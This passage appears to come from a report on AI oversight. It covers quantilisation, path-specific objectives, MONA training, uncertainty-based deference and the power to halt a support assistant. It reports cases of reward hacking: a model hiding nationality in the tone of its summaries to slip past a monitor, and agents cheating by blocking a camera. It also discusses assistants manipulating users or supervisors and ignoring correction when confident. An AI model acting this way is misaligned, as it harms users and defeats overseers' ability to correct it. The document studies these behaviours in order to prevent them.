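*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed, limits the risk in a different way. The agent ranks the actions that a trusted policy might take by their expected score, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, every action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before and the rest become impossible. Since no action becomes more than ten times as likely, the expected harm can't be more than ten times the trusted policy's. In general,

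expected harm ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected harm under the trusted policy

In the earlier example with 100,000 message styles, choosing from the top 10% gave an average true gain of 0.35 points, and choosing from the top 1% gave 0.49. Suppose the trusted styles also do an average of 0.01 points of hidden harm, which those gains don't include. Under the bound, the harm could be as high as 0.1 points for the top 10% and 1 point for the top 1%, so only choosing from the top 10% is certain to do more good than harm.

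MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises work by its then employee Taylor, warns that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated situations. If the assistant picks each of ten messages from the top tenth, a particular series can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted policy. A campaign to talk someone out of her friendships, which the trusted policy would almost never produce by accident, might then become common. To keep the increase at most tenfold, the assistant would have to choose among whole eight-week plans.

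*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the kind of error in the proxy. The guarantee is useful when the proxy may greatly overstate how good an action is but can understate it only by a limited amount. If the proxy may understate it without limit, imitating the trusted policy has the better guarantee. Carey also tested quantilisers on three computer games with misleading scores. They beat an agent that maximised the score in all three, but clearly beat imitation of human players in only one, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. An operator with a good trusted policy may therefore gain little from quantilisation compared with leaving the assistant unchanged.

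*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that generate 75 candidate actions and choose among them at random, favouring those with higher scores. At the better settings, the share of tasks completed safely rose by 8 or 9 percentage points from 43.8%, but choosing too evenly among the candidates lost most of that gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method that lowers the scores of answers that look unusual. On school mathematics problems, the method's accuracy kept rising as the model generated more candidates, while the accuracy of ordinary selection rose and then fell. That fall is easy to notice because mathematics answers can be checked, but an operator choosing how to comfort someone would have to rely on the audit.

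### Removing the reason to influence people

An assistant has less reason to manipulate its users if its score ignores the benefit of doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest marking some parts of the world, such as people's preferences, as "delicate" and scoring an action by what it would achieve if those parts developed as they would have under some default behaviour.

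The woman wants four evenings a week with her friends and has one. The assistant could persuade her to want only one, but a path-specific score would still hold her wish at four. Persuasion would therefore leave the gap at three evenings, while arranging a second evening would cut it to two and score better.

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated service that recommends articles to users, who grow more interested in whatever they see. Their method slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training time rose by less than 15%. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more because they kept showing people the same topics. Removing an agent's reason to change people is therefore enough only if its ordinary behaviour doesn't change them for the worse.

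The method also needs a forecast of what each person would otherwise have come to want, and no experiment can supply that forecast over more than one step without further assumptions. For a support service, the greatest drawback may be that the score excludes good influence. If a man who fears leaving the house comes to enjoy going out, a score that treats his wishes as delicate leaves out that change, even though it is what he came for. The operator could make an exception for changes he asked for at enrolment.

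MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) works on the agent's planning instead. Developers train the agent on each step's immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, never on what actually happens later. The agent therefore gains nothing from a step whose only use is to make later cheating easier. It can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

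In the programming experiment, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward than the one trained ordinarily, but it wrote better programs. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers built the data so that using nationality raised the score. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and its score stayed near the best possible without knowing nationality.

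A third experiment used a simple game in which an agent could cheat by blocking a camera and then scoring twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that agents cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training, and that under MONA with a perfect overseer they cheated in none and 99.9% behaved as intended. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run with this overseer, no agent cheated, but only 11.9% behaved as intended. These agents had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so many may not have learned the game yet.

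MONA fails when the approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used its result as the approval, the hidden nationality signals came back. This is a problem for an agent meant to adapt to evidence. As a compromise, overseers could consider trial results but approve a kind of message only if they understood why it had worked. They would still make some mistakes, and the assistant would never discover a helpful approach that they couldn't understand. MONA also doesn't prevent flattery within a single reply. In early 2025, its developers advised trying better monitoring first and keeping MONA for systems whose tricks people could no longer detect.

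### An agent that is unsure of its target

Developers can also design an agent to treat the rating as evidence of what people want, and to remain uncertain about it. Such an agent has a reason to ask. Suppose the assistant thinks a new approach has a 60% chance of improving someone's life by 2 points and a 40% chance of making it worse by 2. The expected gains are:

- acting without asking: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4
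- asking a supervisor who can tell which is true, and acting only if she agrees: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

Asking is worth an extra 0.8 points, and for the same reason the assistant should welcome a supervisor who can switch it off. But it gains nothing by asking if it is certain that the approach is good, and it expects to do better by ignoring the supervisor if it believes she is right less than 60% of the time. An agent that is confident but wrong about its target would therefore stop deferring when people most need to correct it.

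The assistant can influence the supervisor too. Suppose its descriptions are so persuasive that she approves every good approach and 90% of the bad ones. Asking her is then worth 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.48 points, barely more than acting alone. An agent that wanted the better outcome would have no reason to mislead her, because doing so would destroy most of the value of her advice. But if training rewards approval itself, it rewards the agent for being persuasive. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a MONA agent still has this incentive to influence whoever approves its actions.

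The supervisor should therefore see users' messages and outcomes for herself, not just the assistant's summary. The operator can give some of the same proposals, neutrally worded, to a second supervisor and check how often the two agree. The operator should also use the audit to check whether the first supervisor's approvals still predict better interviews. If they don't, she may have started to judge proposals as the assistant does.

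### Who can halt the service

At least three parties need the power to stop the assistant. A user must be able to end its messages with one action, without giving a reason. A staff member on duty must be able to pause it for everyone without a manager's permission, because a harmful update can reach all 2,000 users in an evening. The independent evaluator must also be able to pause it when harms reach the preset limit, such as nine emergency admissions per 1,000 people, because the operator may have money or a reputation at stake. The operator alone should not be able to restart it after such a pause. The assistant may ask for a halt but must not be able to block, delay or reverse one.

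Shutting the assistant down suddenly can hurt people who rely on it every night. The operator should have people ready to contact those users and practise the handover in advance. Freezing the assistant at its last audited version does much less damage than shutting it down, so the evaluator should be free to order a freeze on suspicion alone.
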